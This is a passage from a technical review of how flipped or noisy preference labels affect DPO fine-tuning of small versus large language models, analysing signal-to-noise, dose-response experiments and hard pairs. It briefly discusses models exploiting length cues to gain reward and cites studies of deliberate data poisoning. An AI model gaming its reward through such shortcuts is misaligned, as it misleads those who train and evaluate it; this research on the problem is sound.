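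(1 − 2ε) / ( 2·√(ε(1 − ε)) )

The length of v cancels out of the signal-to-noise ratio. A model with longer vectors therefore takes bigger steps, but they are just as reliable. Averaging over n pairs multiplies the ratio by √n, so we can calculate the noise scale, which is the number of pairs needed for the signal to equal the noise.

| Flipped pairs | Signal-to-noise ratio per pair | Pairs needed for signal to equal noise |
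|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.33 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 0.75 | 1.8 |
| 30% | 0.44 | 5.3 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 24 |

Raising the share of flipped labels from 20% to 40% means training needs 13.5 times as many pairs to get an equally reliable update direction. The signal-to-noise ratio also falls during training, because correctly labeled pairs lose weight. With 20% of labels flipped, it drops from 0.75 at a margin of zero to 0.17 at a margin of 1. A model that learns the correct order sooner therefore gets noisier updates sooner, which fits what McCandlish and colleagues found in large models.

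Real pairs do not all push in the same direction. Let μ be the average of the vectors v when every label is correct, and s² their average squared length. The ratio a = |μ|²/s² measures how far the pairs agree. It is 1 if all the vectors are identical and close to 0 if they point in unrelated directions. At the start of training, the noise scale is then

1 / [ a · (1 − 2ε)² ] − 1

Model size can affect the noise scale only through a. If a is 0.01 in a large model and 0.005 in a small one, the noise scale with clean labels is 99 pairs for the large model and 199 for the small one. With 20% of labels flipped, it rises to about 277 and 555. The small model needs about twice as many pairs per batch in both cases, but the flips multiply the requirement by about 2.8 for both models. Less agreement would therefore make a small model harder to train on any data, but not proportionally more sensitive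 to wrong labels.

### Can layers and attention heads average out noise?

Training averages gradients over the examples in a batch, and common training methods also keep a running average over recent steps. Neither kind of averaging involves the number of layers or attention heads (the parts of a layer that relate words to one another). Yao and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they explain (b) by saying that small models have too few layers and heads to "average out noisy gradients".

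Extra layers could not average out the error from a wrong label either. Flipping a label reverses the whole of v, so every layer and every head gets a push in the wrong direction. Averaging helps when errors are at least partly independent, but here each layer's error comes from the same wrong label, so adding layers just adds more reversed pushes.

A large model may have more room to keep unrelated pairs apart. In a space with very many dimensions, two random vectors are nearly at right angles. A training step on one pair would then barely change the margin of another, so a flipped pair would mostly affect its own margin. In a small model, it might affect the margins of other pairs more.

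In *The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion*, Sankararaman, De and colleagues (2019) proved that, with standard random starting weights, the gradients of different examples oppose one another less in wider networks and more in deeper ones. They found the same pattern in experiments with image classifiers. Small language models are usually both narrower and shallower than large ones, so the two effects work against each other. Fine-tuning also starts from trained weights instead of random ones, so it is hard to say whether either result applies.

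If flips are random, greater overlap between pairs would not in itself make a small model worse off, because the overlap that lets a flipped pair harm its neighbours also lets a correct pair help them, and most pairs are correct. Overlap could hurt the model if its sign varies from one unrelated pair to the next, since this adds variance without adding a consistent direction. In the formula above, that means a lower a.

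To support this reading, someone would have to compute the vectors of the same preference pairs in a small and a large model, at equal margins, and show that the value of a is lower in the small one. None of the studies described here made this comparison. The finding would explain why small models need larger batches, but not why wrong labels in particular should harm them more.

### Falling back on easy cues

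Hypothesis (c) has the most direct support. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on pairs of summaries. They then had the models write new summaries and calculated how much of the variation in implicit reward the summaries' length could explain. Length explained clearly more of the variation in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the other two.

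The smallest model also deteriorated sooner. As training moved it away from the reference model, its summaries began to get worse almost at once with all three losses tested (DPO, IPO and SLiC). The largest model declined less, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. Size seems to matter differently in the older pipeline, which uses a separate reward model. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) summarises earlier work in which this kind of deterioration depended on the size of the reward model but only weakly on the size of the language model being trained. In DPO the same model serves as both, so a smaller language model also means a smaller reward model.

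Length can explain a larger share of the variation in a small model simply because the model has learned little else, even if it rewards each extra word no more than a large model does. The 1-billion-parameter model was also less skilled before preference training. Length explained more in models of every size when a high β kept them close to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues use "limited capacity" to cover both having few parameters and having little freedom to move away from the reference model, so training settings could produce the same effect as small size.

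Yao and colleagues overstate what their results show about length. On AlpacaEval, where a stronger language model judges answers to 805 prompts, their models had win rates of 31 to 36% against an older model, but only 13 to 17% after a correction for length. They see this as length exploitation that small size makes worse. But the starting model already had a win rate of 32.9% and a corrected rate of 16.4%. After DPO, these were 34.4% and 15.0%. Both changes are smaller than the standard deviation of about 1.7 points that they report, and they had no larger model to compare with.

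Hypothesis (c) also makes the unexpected prediction that added label flips might reduce a small model's accuracy less than a large model's. An easy cue such as length may be present in 10,000 pairs of a dataset, and a fine distinction in only 20. If the pairs that share a feature push in the same direction, the signal-to-noise ratio for that feature grows with the square root of their number. With 20% flips, the ratio is 75 for length and 3.4 for the fine distinction, so a capable model can learn both. With 40% flips, the ratio is still about 20 for length but falls to 0.9 for the fine distinction, which is too low to learn it. The added flips therefore remove the accuracy a large model gained from the fine distinction, which a small model that never learned it didn't have.

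## Experiments that add noise to the pairs of one small model

To measure how much wrong labels hurt a model, researchers can flip a known share of the labels in its training set, train the model, and repeat with other shares. Plotting performance against the share flipped gives a dose-response curve. Gao and colleagues published an early one for T5-Large, which has 770 million parameters. Later curves come mostly from papers that propose noise-resistant losses and use plain DPO for comparison. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) uses Pythia-2.8B. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 3.2 billion parameters, just above the usual limit for a small model. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses Pythia-1B as its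 main model, and *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) uses Qwen2.5-1.5B as its main model.

| Model | Preference pairs | Added noise | Noise rates | Repetition | Judge of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large (0.77B) | The model's own answers to TL;DR and Anthropic-Helpful prompts | Three types | 5–50% | 5–10 seeds | Reward model (11B) |
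| Pythia-1B | UltraFeedback; HH_Golden | Depends on the pair's content | 0–40% | Accuracy averaged over 5 test samples | DeepSeek-V3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19,852 from UltraFeedback | Random flips | 0–30% | 3 training seeds | Reward model (8B) |
| Pythia-2.8B | Anthropic-HH | Random flips | 0–40% | One figure per rate | GPT-4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20,000 each from Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback | Random flips | 0–40% | 10 seeds for sampling answers | GPT-4o mini |

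### How the damage grows with the noise rate

Gao and colleagues had the cleanest design. Their model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the researchers grouped these at random into four pairs. An 11-billion-parameter "gold" reward model then picked the better answer in each pair. The same gold model later judged the results, so at a noise rate of zero, no training label disagreed with the judge. The win rate was the share of test prompts on which the gold model scored the trained model's answer above the starting model's, so a win rate of 50% means training brought no improvement.

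At noise rates below 30%, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The model still did better than its starting point when 45% of the labels were wrong, but slightly worse at 50%, where the labels are random. These figures imply a win rate of very roughly 70% at a noise rate of 40%.

Random flips shrink the average training step, which helps explain this shape. At a noise rate of ε, they multiply the average step at the start of training by 1 − 2ε, leaving 60% of it at 20% noise, 20% at 40% noise, and nothing at 50%. Each ten points of noise shrinks the average step by the same amount, but the win rate falls unevenly because a model that has had more than enough training can tolerate smaller steps, while one trained with a fifth of the normal step has no surplus training to lose. At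 50%, only the random variation between steps remains, and random changes to a trained model are more likely to make it worse than better.

The three types of noise differed in which pairs they affected. Random noise flipped every pair with the same probability. "Stochastic" noise labeled the answer with the higher gold score as better with probability σ(gap/γ), where the gap is the difference between the two gold scores. Errors therefore fell mostly on pairs with close scores, and a larger γ produced more errors. "Gaussian" noise added a random error to each answer's score before comparing the two, as an imperfect reward model would. At the same noise rate, all three did about the same harm.

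That is a little surprising, since a wrong label on a close pair ought to matter less than one on a clear-cut pair. But if all pairs had equally long vectors pointing the same way, the average first step would depend only on the overall share of wrong labels, not on which pairs had them. The amount of noise also depends heavily on how noise is defined. If the gold scores are taken as rewards, stochastic labels with γ = 1 follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Gao and colleagues needed a γ of 0.9 to reach 20% noise on the summaries and 1.25 to reach 25%, so a judge who followed the Bradley-Terry model perfectly would count as about 21% noisy there. On the dialogues, the same judge would count as about 29% noisy.

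The type of noise did matter for one remedy that Gao and colleagues tested, which was to discard pairs whose gold scores were close together. This did nothing against random noise, because the remaining pairs had the same share of flips. Against the other two types it raised the win rate at every noise rate, even with a cut-off that removed more than half of the pairs. It is plausible that a lower share of flips can make up for losing that many pairs, since by the earlier calculation a batch with 30% flips needs about three times as many pairs as one with 20% to give an equally reliable direction. A stricter cut-off left too few pairs and made the model worse. The filter also relied on the gold scores, which nobody has outside a simulation.

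In the experiments on Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-3B, which flipped labels at random in existing datasets, DPO's accuracy fell more slowly as the share of flipped labels rose. Accuracy is the share of test pairs on which the chosen answer gets the higher implicit reward.

| Added flips | Pythia-2.8B, accuracy | Pythia-2.8B, win rate | Llama-3.2-3B, win rate (Anthropic-HH) | Llama-3.2-3B, win rate (UltraFeedback) |
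|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.6% | 54.4% | 84.5% | 60.3% |
| 10% | 62.3% | – | – | – |
| 20% | 61.3% | – | 81.8% | 58.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | – | 81.5% | 57.0% |
| 40% | 55.2% | 49.0% | 79.6% | 55.5% |

Pythia's accuracy fell by 2.4 points over the first 20 points of added flips and by 6.1 over the next 20, so this curve steepens too. The Llama curves are closer to straight lines. Nishimori and colleagues used ten seeds to sample ten sets of answers from each trained model, but they did not repeat the training. Their significance tests therefore don't account for chance differences between training runs, which may explain the small irregularities in the curves.

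These datasets may contain wrong labels before any flips are added. If a quarter of the labels are already wrong, flipping 20% of all labels at random raises the noise rate to 35%, and flipping 40% raises it to 45%. Wu and colleagues suspect that Anthropic-HH already contains noise, because their noise-resistant loss beat DPO on it even before they added any flips.

Errors in the test labels also make the measured loss of accuracy smaller than the real one. Suppose that a quarter of the test labels in Anthropic-HH are wrong, in line with the relabelling by Yeh, Wang and colleagues, and that the errors are random. A measured accuracy of 63.6% then corresponds to a true accuracy of 77%, and 55.2% corresponds to 60%. The real loss would be about 17 points, twice the measured loss.

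The win rates are hard to compare with those for T5-Large because both groups compared their models' answers with fixed answers from outside the model, not with the starting model's own. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct could already follow instructions before this training, so it may have beaten most of the reference answers from the start. Noise could then take away only the part of the 84.5% that DPO had added, and a loss of five points could be a small share of that gain or most of it.

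### What a second pass through noisy data does

If noise harms small models mainly because they memorize wrong labels, a second pass through the same noisy pairs should make them worse. Luo and colleagues measured their model after one pass and after two. They used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a much smaller set of added ones. The added parameters would still have had far more capacity than needed to memorize 20,000 labels. An eight-billion-parameter reward model compared the model's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a baseline trained by DPO for two passes on labels without added flips, so a score of 50% means the model did as well as the baseline.

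| Added flips | Win rate, one pass | Win rate, two passes | Accuracy, one pass | Accuracy, two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.8% | 50.0% | 64.7% | 66.7% |
| 10% | 33.6% | 45.9% | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| 20% | 30.1% | 41.7% | 65.7% | 64.8% |
| 30% | 26.4% | 34.5% | 65.9% | 65.3% |

The second pass raised the win rate at every noise rate, by about 12 points when up to 20% of the pairs were flipped and by 8 points when 30% were. Any harm from memorising flipped pairs was therefore smaller than the benefit of training again on the rest.

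Slower learning accounts for most of the pattern. With 10% flips, the average push is 0.8 times its normal size, so one pass is equivalent to about 0.8 of a clean pass. With 30% flips, the factor is 0.4, so two passes are also equivalent to about 0.8. The win rates in these two settings were 33.6% and 34.5%. Similarly, two passes with 10% flips are equivalent to about 1.6 clean passes, and two with 20% flips to about 1.2. Linear interpolation between the results for one and two clean passes predicts win rates of 45.1% and 40.2%, and the measured rates were 45.9% and 41.7%. The calculation is crude because it ignores the changing learning rate and the growth of the margins, but it comes this close without assuming any overfitting.

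The training settings also make slow learning likely. Luo and colleagues set β to 0.01, a tenth of the value used for Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-3B. With 20% of pairs flipped, the push on a pair falls to zero at a margin of 1.39. To reach that margin at this β with 200-token answers, the model would have to make each token of the chosen answer about 41% more probable and each token of the rejected one about 29% less. A run of 621 updates probably stops well short of that margin.

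Wu and colleagues saw the slowing directly when they trained GPT-2-large, which is about the size of T5-Large, to write positive film reviews. With 10% or 30% of the pairs flipped, the model moved away from the reference model more slowly during a single pass through the data. With 40% flipped, it also got less reward at a given distance from the reference model, and lowering β did not make up the difference.

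The accuracy figures for Qwen2.5-1.5B show a hint of overfitting. Without added flips, the second pass raised accuracy on unflipped test pairs by 2.0 points. With 20% and 30% flips, it lowered accuracy by 0.9 and 0.6 points. These drops are small but somewhat larger than the variation between seeds (0.2 to 0.4 points). They match the sign of memorisation described earlier, where accuracy on new pairs falls with more passes. They do not explain the lower win rates, because after one pass the win rate was already 11 points lower with flips than without, while accuracy was, if anything, slightly higher.

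Further evidence comes from a method proposed by Luo and colleagues, which gives less weight to pairs whose labels the model strongly contradicts. In the second pass, it singled out about 30% of the flipped pairs, compared with 11 to 13% of the others. The model had already trained on each pair once and still contradicted many of the wrong labels, so it can't have memorized them all. This is a lenient test, however, because the method had been reducing the influence of those labels on training.

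Gao and colleagues tried two common remedies for overfitting on T5-Large, a higher β and more dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network during training. Raising β did not reduce the harm from noise and sometimes added to it, and more dropout made the results clearly worse. If memorised labels had been the main problem, at least one of these remedies should have helped. If the flips had mainly weakened the training signal, a higher β would be the wrong remedy, because it further shrinks the changes the model makes in response to the labels.

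### Flips that follow a pattern

Random flips contradict one another, so a model can still learn the true preference by following the majority of labels. Xu and colleagues studied how Pythia-1B responded to flips that depended on the pair. They used a formula to calculate a value for each pair from features such as the answers' lengths, and flipped the label if the value was at least 0.8. They adjusted the formula to flip the desired share of labels, and evaluated the model on pairs with unflipped labels.

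If the model learned this pattern and applied it to new pairs, it would give the wrong order wherever the formula would have reversed the label. If its accuracy without flips is a, its accuracy with flips should then fall to a(1 − η) + (1 − a)η, where η is the share of reversed labels. The results for DPO come close to this prediction.

| Reversed labels | HH_Golden, measured | HH_Golden, predicted | UltraFeedback, measured | UltraFeedback, predicted |
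|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | – | 68.2% | – |
| 10% | 93.5% | 89.1% | 61.8% | 64.6% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 79.3% | 58.6% | 60.9% |
| 30% | 73.3% | 69.6% | 55.4% | 57.3% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 59.8% | 51.9% | 53.6% |

HH_Golden is a version of Anthropic-HH in which the chosen and rejected answers differ much more, so the model could order almost every pair when the labels were correct. It lost most of that ability at a 40% noise rate, and its performance fell even at low noise rates, where T5-Large's had stayed flat. Part of the first drop on UltraFeedback may have another cause, because Xu and colleagues removed pairs with similar scores from the training data only in the runs with flipped labels.

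The model made these errors on new pairs, so it had not simply memorised wrong labels. Larger batches can average out noisy updates, but they would not help here, because the reversed labels consistently push the model in the same direction on pairs of the same kind. A more capable model might learn such a pattern even better.

The win rates are much less regular. On HH_Golden, the model beat its starting point on 87% of prompts with no pairs reversed but on only 34% with 10% reversed. On UltraFeedback, the win rate fell from 67% to 56% with 20% reversed, then rose to about 64% with 30% and 40% reversed, where the model could hardly order the test pairs. With 1,000 prompts, the choice of prompts alone gives a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is too small to explain an eight-point rise. Reversals linked to length may have changed how much the model wrote, and this may have affected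 the judge's choices. Whatever the cause, how well a model orders pairs can be a poor guide to how well it writes.

### Why these curves do not settle the question of size

All five small models did worse with noisy labels on at least one measure, and T5-Large declined most when the noise rate approached one half. It lost 20 to 30 points of win rate between noise rates of 40% and 50%, while Llama-3.2-3B, four times as large, lost five points over the whole range of noise rates tested on it. Size may not explain this gap, because the two experiments also differ in the source of the pairs, the opponent, the judge, the value of β and the noise already in the pairs, and any of these could produce it. Wu and colleagues also trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, but they did not vary the share of flipped labels for it.

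An effect of training length can also be mistaken for an effect of model size. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, flipping 30% of the pairs lowered the same model's win rate by 11.4 points after one pass over the data and by 15.5 after two. If a small model and a large one learn at different speeds, they will be at different points on their learning curves after the same number of steps. The same flips may then harm one model more than the other, even if both would end up equally good.

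Even an experiment with several model sizes needs a definition of "harmed more". Xu and colleagues also trained two larger models on UltraFeedback, with 20% and 40% of the labels reversed. The last column below shows what share of its lead over random guessing (50%) each model lost when the reversed labels rose from 20% to 40%.

| Model | Accuracy, 20% reversed | Accuracy, 40% reversed | Points lost | Share of lead lost |
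|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 58.6% | 51.9% | 6.8 | 78% |
| Mistral-7B | 71.4% | 62.1% | 9.3 | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.9% | 65.0% | 8.9 | 37% |

The smallest model lost the fewest points but the largest share of its lead over guessing, and it had little of that lead left at 20% noise. The three models come from different families and had different pre-training, so neither measure isolates the effect of the number of parameters.

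## Experiments that compare small and large models

Testing whether noise harms small models more would require training several sizes from one model family on the same pairs, at several noise rates, and comparing the resulting curves. No known experiment has done this with DPO. Xu and colleagues came closest, using models with one, seven and eight billion parameters, but each was from a different family. Other researchers have varied size alongside something related to noise, such as flipped labels in reward models, the difficulty of the pairs, or how far training lets a model move from its starting point.

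Experiments on deliberate tampering are of little help in predicting how noise affects models of different sizes, because planted examples share a pattern that a more capable model may learn better. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, found that the effect of size on DPO-trained models differed between model families. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that larger models were generally more affected, though one family was probably an exception.

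### Flipped labels in reward models

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) randomly flipped labels in the training data of separate reward models with 350 million to seven billion parameters. A reward model scores each answer and trains with the same loss as DPO, applied to the difference between two scores, so flipped labels should affect it in a similar way. The table shows how much of its best test accuracy each model kept when 30% of the labels were flipped.

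| Dataset | OPT (0.35B) | TinyLlama (1B) | Llama 2 (7B) | Llama 2 Chat (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| LMSYS (chat) | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |

The smallest model kept a larger share of its accuracy than Llama 2 did on all four datasets, contrary to what Yao and colleagues' claim predicts. But this measure favors weak models, because guessing gives 50% accuracy. If flipped labels reduced two models to guessing, one that reaches 60% with clean labels would keep 83% of its accuracy, while one that reaches 75% would keep only 67%.

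The starting model also seems to matter at least as much as size. The two Llama 2 models are the same size, but on Anthropic-HH the chat version kept 93% of its accuracy and the other kept 79%. The chat version's earlier preference training had used part of that dataset, including some of the unflipped labels.

Llama 2 lost the largest share of its accuracy on three of the four datasets when preference labels were flipped. One would expect flipped labels to hurt larger models less, because they weaken the training signal much as a loss of data would. Shen and colleagues also found that the seven-billion-parameter models gained less than the smaller ones when the number of training pairs doubled. Pre-training could explain the Llama 2 result, since OPT, TinyLlama and Llama 2 were pre-trained on different data.

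At every size, the reward models' predicted probabilities moved toward 50% as the noise rate rose. This fits the earlier calculation that random flips shrink the best attainable margin without changing its sign, which also explains how accuracy can hold steady while the scores become less informative.

Shen and colleagues trained models of different sizes on pairs selected because their two answers differed clearly in content, and on a random sample of the same number of pairs. The 350-million-parameter model often did better with the selected pairs, while the larger models showed little difference. Small models may therefore need pairs whose answers differ more clearly, but this experiment did not vary how many labels were wrong.

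### The hardest pairs and the size of the model

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, make a claim close to that of Yao and colleagues. They argue that some preference pairs are too difficult for a given model, and that training on them makes the model worse even when the labels are right. (This is a different group from the Gao, Alon and Metzler who added noise to T5-Large.)

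One of their two measures of difficulty is a pair's learned step, the earliest training step after which its margin stays above 0.4 for the rest of the run. They measure it on pairs that the model does not train on, so the result does not depend on when the pair appeared in training. With their β of 0.01 and answers of 200 tokens, a margin of 0.4 corresponds to each token of the chosen answer becoming about 10% more probable and each token of the rejected answer about 10% less.

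Finding the learned step requires testing the model after every update, so the researchers mostly use validation loss, which needs less computation. They split the dataset in half at random, train a model with DPO on each half, and calculate each pair's DPO loss using the model that wasn't trained on it. They do this three times and average the losses for each pair. Across the four models they checked, the two measures ranked pairs very similarly, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.93.

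When a pair's validation loss is above log 2, or 0.69, a model trained on other pairs ranks its two responses in the opposite order from the label. Flipping the label of a correctly labelled pair with a margin of 1, for example, raises its loss from 0.31 to 1.31. The model can also misrank a difficult pair whose label is correct, so validation loss does not distinguish difficult pairs from flipped ones.

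Gao, Li and colleagues also found that models with two to nine billion parameters learned 300 test pairs in much the same order, whatever data they had trained on. They take this as evidence that difficulty is a property of the pair. But a wrong label is also a property of the pair, and would make every competent model slower to learn it.

Removing the hardest pairs, those with high validation loss, helped. On UltraFeedback, four models with seven to nine billion parameters did better when they trained only on the easiest half, and it made little difference whether those pairs came in random order or from easy to hard. The same held for the easiest 60% of Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, a smaller and cleaner dataset of about 7,000 pairs. The hard pairs hurt performance more in UltraFeedback, which is known to contain wrong labels, as Gao, Li and colleagues note.

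One experiment tested whether capacity sets the limit by training Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on the Argilla data, sorted from easy to hard. It included ten runs for each size and measured win rates against GPT-4 Turbo at several points in training, with a reward model as the judge. A parabola fitted to the results for each size peaked after 63.7% of the data for the 3B model, 71.2% for the 7B model and 81.3% for the 14B model.

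This is the best evidence that larger models can use more of a dataset, but it doesn't show that they tolerate wrong labels better. Suppose that 10% of the labels are wrong and that each model does best when training stops at the first pair whose label differs from the model's own ordering. If a model orders a fraction *a* of unseen pairs correctly, its orderings match 0.9*a* + 0.1(1 − *a*) of the labels. The three peaks would then require the accuracies below.

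| Model | Measured peak | Accuracy that would produce it | Wrong labels among the pairs after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.7% | 67% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% | 77% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.3% | 89% | 48% |

In this example, every model has the same wrong labels in its training data, and all are equally sensitive to them. The peak moves only because the larger models agree with more of the correct labels when ranking the responses in each pair. They also sort the wrongly labelled pairs more cleanly toward the end, where stopping early avoids them. This is consistent with a result from Gao, Li and colleagues, in which the 7B model did slightly worse when trained on pairs sorted by 3B models than on pairs sorted by models of its own size.

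Training length may also contribute. When the pairs are sorted from easy to hard, a model that has seen 64% of them has also completed 64% of its updates, so a peak at that point might mean that the pairs have become too hard or that the model has trained for too long. Gao, Li and colleagues ran the comparison with shuffled easy pairs on the 7B to 9B models, but not on the 3B or 14B model. The starting models also differed, because supervised fine-tuning used a learning rate four times as high for the 3B model as for the 14B model.

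All the models in the capacity test had at least three billion parameters. The peak moved by about eight percentage points for each doubling in size. If that trend continued below three billion, the peak would be at a little over 40% of the data for a model with half a billion parameters. This is a guess about the models Yao and colleagues had in mind, because the trend is based on only three points.

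### Whether the hardest pairs have wrong labels

Gao, Li and colleagues tried to rule out three other explanations for the harm from difficult pairs, using Mistral-7B and the Argilla data:

- **Wrong labels.** They flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs. Performance still declined when training reached them.
- **A shift in the data.** Hard pairs might differ in kind from easy ones, so that a model forgets what it learned earlier. They mixed randomly chosen pairs into every batch, which did not help.
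- **A poor learning rate.** Raising or lowering it neither removed the decline nor delayed it.

The first test shows less than they infer from it. Flipping every label in a block makes the labels more accurate only if more than half of them were wrong. Since the block held 40% of the dataset, flipping it could help only if more than 20% of all labels were wrong, even if all the wrong labels were in the block. If 15% were wrong and all of those were in the block, flipping would raise the block's noise rate from 37.5% to 62.5%. The test is therefore evidence against most of the hardest pairs having wrong labels, but a large minority could still be mislabeled.

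This result is also consistent with ambiguous pairs, because flipping the label on a near-tie leaves it as uninformative as before. If most of the block had been difficult but correctly labelled, however, flipping should have made the decline clearly worse, because the model would have been training on mostly wrong labels.

Gao, Li and colleagues also print examples from three points in the ranking. The easiest pairs contrast a plain answer with a rambling one that includes giggles and stage directions. Around the point where performance starts to fall, the labels are right but the tasks require skill, such as adding an eight-digit number to a 15-digit one or translating from Japanese into Filipino. The researchers describe the very hardest pairs as "likely mislabeled", among other problems. In one, the prompt asks only for punctuation, but the chosen answer adds a long description of the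 Alaskan coast, while the rejected answer just punctuates the text. Although three examples per level can't establish proportions, they suggest that difficult but correctly labeled pairs appear earlier in the ranking and that wrong labels are concentrated among the very hardest pairs.

Two further results suggest that the discarded pairs were a mixture. An experiment on UltraFeedback compared deleting the hardest half of the pairs with correcting labels that conflicted with a reward model's predictions. It measured performance by length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval.

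| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 15.1% | 18.2% |
| DPO with corrected labels | 15.4% | 19.1% |
| DPO on the easiest half | 27.1% | 24.9% |

The figures for ordinary DPO came from another paper, so part of the gain may come from differences in training. Still, corrections added less than a point. Yeh and Li saw a similar pattern on PKU-SafeRLHF. They selected pairs for having unreliable labels, and found that deleting those pairs helped while reversing them did harm. The fact that deletion worked better than reversal therefore does not show whether the pairs were too difficult, ambiguous or simply poor.

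The second result is that deleting hard pairs can lower a model's score. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Mistral-7B scored 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after training on the easiest half of the pairs. Keeping 60% of the pairs raised the score to 28.6%. Some of the drop occurred because the model often gave the right answer in a conversational style that the test did not accept. But the other three models also scored lower than with ordinary DPO, by 0.8 to 6.1 points. At least some of the hard pairs probably had correct labels and were useful for training, so deletion is a crude remedy when much of the dataset is hard for a small model.

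### How far training moves a small model

In their summarisation experiments, where small models declined soonest, Rafailov and colleagues also measured how far models of different sizes moved during training. They used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over answers that the trained model writes. It is zero for a model that has not changed. A low β lets the divergence grow large, so they describe β as setting a "KL budget".

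They trained each of the three Pythia sizes (1B to 6.9B) for one pass through the data and tried seven values of β with each loss, including SLiC, which stops training on a pair once its margin is large enough. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the divergence grew, win rates first rose and then fell, a pattern known as over-optimization. They fitted it with the curve

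win rate = d · (a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence

and a and b are constants. The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). A parabola in d fitted about as well, so the exact formula matters less than the hump.

With the same settings, the 1B model moved much further from its reference model than the larger ones and won less often. Of the results from these experiments, this is the closest to evidence for the second part of Yao and colleagues' explanation, that noisy gradients move small models more. However, a small model might move further in response to every label, right or wrong. Rafailov and colleagues used the same labels throughout, so they did not test whether the extra movement grows when labels are flipped, as it should if noise is the cause.

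Over-optimization can also happen with perfect labels, because a dataset contains only a tiny fraction of all possible answers and the loss depends only on those. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a prompt with three possible answers. One label prefers the first answer to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and no pair includes the third. The two labels cancel, so the loss is lowest when the first two answers are equally probable. The model can give each of them a probability of one half, or it can give both a probability of zero and the third answer a probability of one. The contradictory labels keep the example simple, but the model can favour the third answer because no pair includes it, and models of every size can favour unseen answers for the same reason.

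Flipped labels may hide over-optimization. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2-large moved away from its reference model more slowly when some labels were flipped. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, 6.9B models with loose KL budgets performed best after a quarter of the data and then declined. If a small model has passed its peak by the end of a clean run, a few flips could leave it closer to that peak and make it look robust to noise, or even improved by it. The same flips could hold back a larger model that was still improving.

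For any one model size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relation between how accurately a model's implicit rewards ordered test pairs and how often its summaries won. Comparing sizes by accuracy, as in the reward model comparison, may therefore give a different answer from comparing the text that models write.

### What happens to small models on clean data

Fine-tuning can also harm small models when the training answers are correct. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (October 2026) used Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Its author registered the design before running the main experiments. The models trained on answers to two-choice questions, with no preference pairs. The study measured how many examples each model needed to reach a target, such as choosing a false answer no more than 10% of the time. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had to stay within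 two points of its starting value.

Larger models needed fewer examples. With each doubling in model size, the number roughly halved for the false-answer target and fell by about 30% for a second target, which concerned questions about power-seeking and similar dispositions. The 0.5B model met these two targets in only one of six runs, because it lost capability during training. In repeats of both experiments with another model family, Qwen3, the 0.6B model never met either target.

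Much of the size trend came from differences in the models' starting error rates and from the inclusion of the smallest model. Before training, the 0.5B model chose the false answer 53% of the time and the 72B model 12%, so the larger model had little left to correct. When the target was to halve each model's own rate, each doubling in model size reduced the number of examples needed by about 26%, compared with 47% for the original target measured in the same way. For dispositions in the Qwen3 family, leaving out the 0.6B model shrank the reduction per doubling from about 38% to 10%, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

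*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* also cites earlier work on preference training itself, which found that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced the general ability of models below about ten billion parameters but improved that of models with 13 and 52 billion. If small models lose ability even when trained on clean data, a poor result after training on noisy pairs is not enough to show that the noise caused it.

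Small size may not fully explain the losses in the Qwen experiments either. The models also differ in architecture and pre-training, and all used the same learning rate. The added trainable parameters made up 0.3% of the 72B model but as much as 2% of the 0.5B model. A lower learning rate might have let the smallest model reach its targets with smaller losses.

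## Training on the distribution of rewards: Alignment via Optimal Transport

The third part of Yao and colleagues' claim about small models is that the remedy, AOT, smooths training and keeps a small model from overfitting to noisy or ambiguous pairs, because it compares whole distributions of answers. *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method and tested it on models with seven and eight billion parameters. Its argument for AOT is based on first-order stochastic dominance, a way of ranking distributions, and doesn't depend on model size.

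### When one set of rewards dominates another

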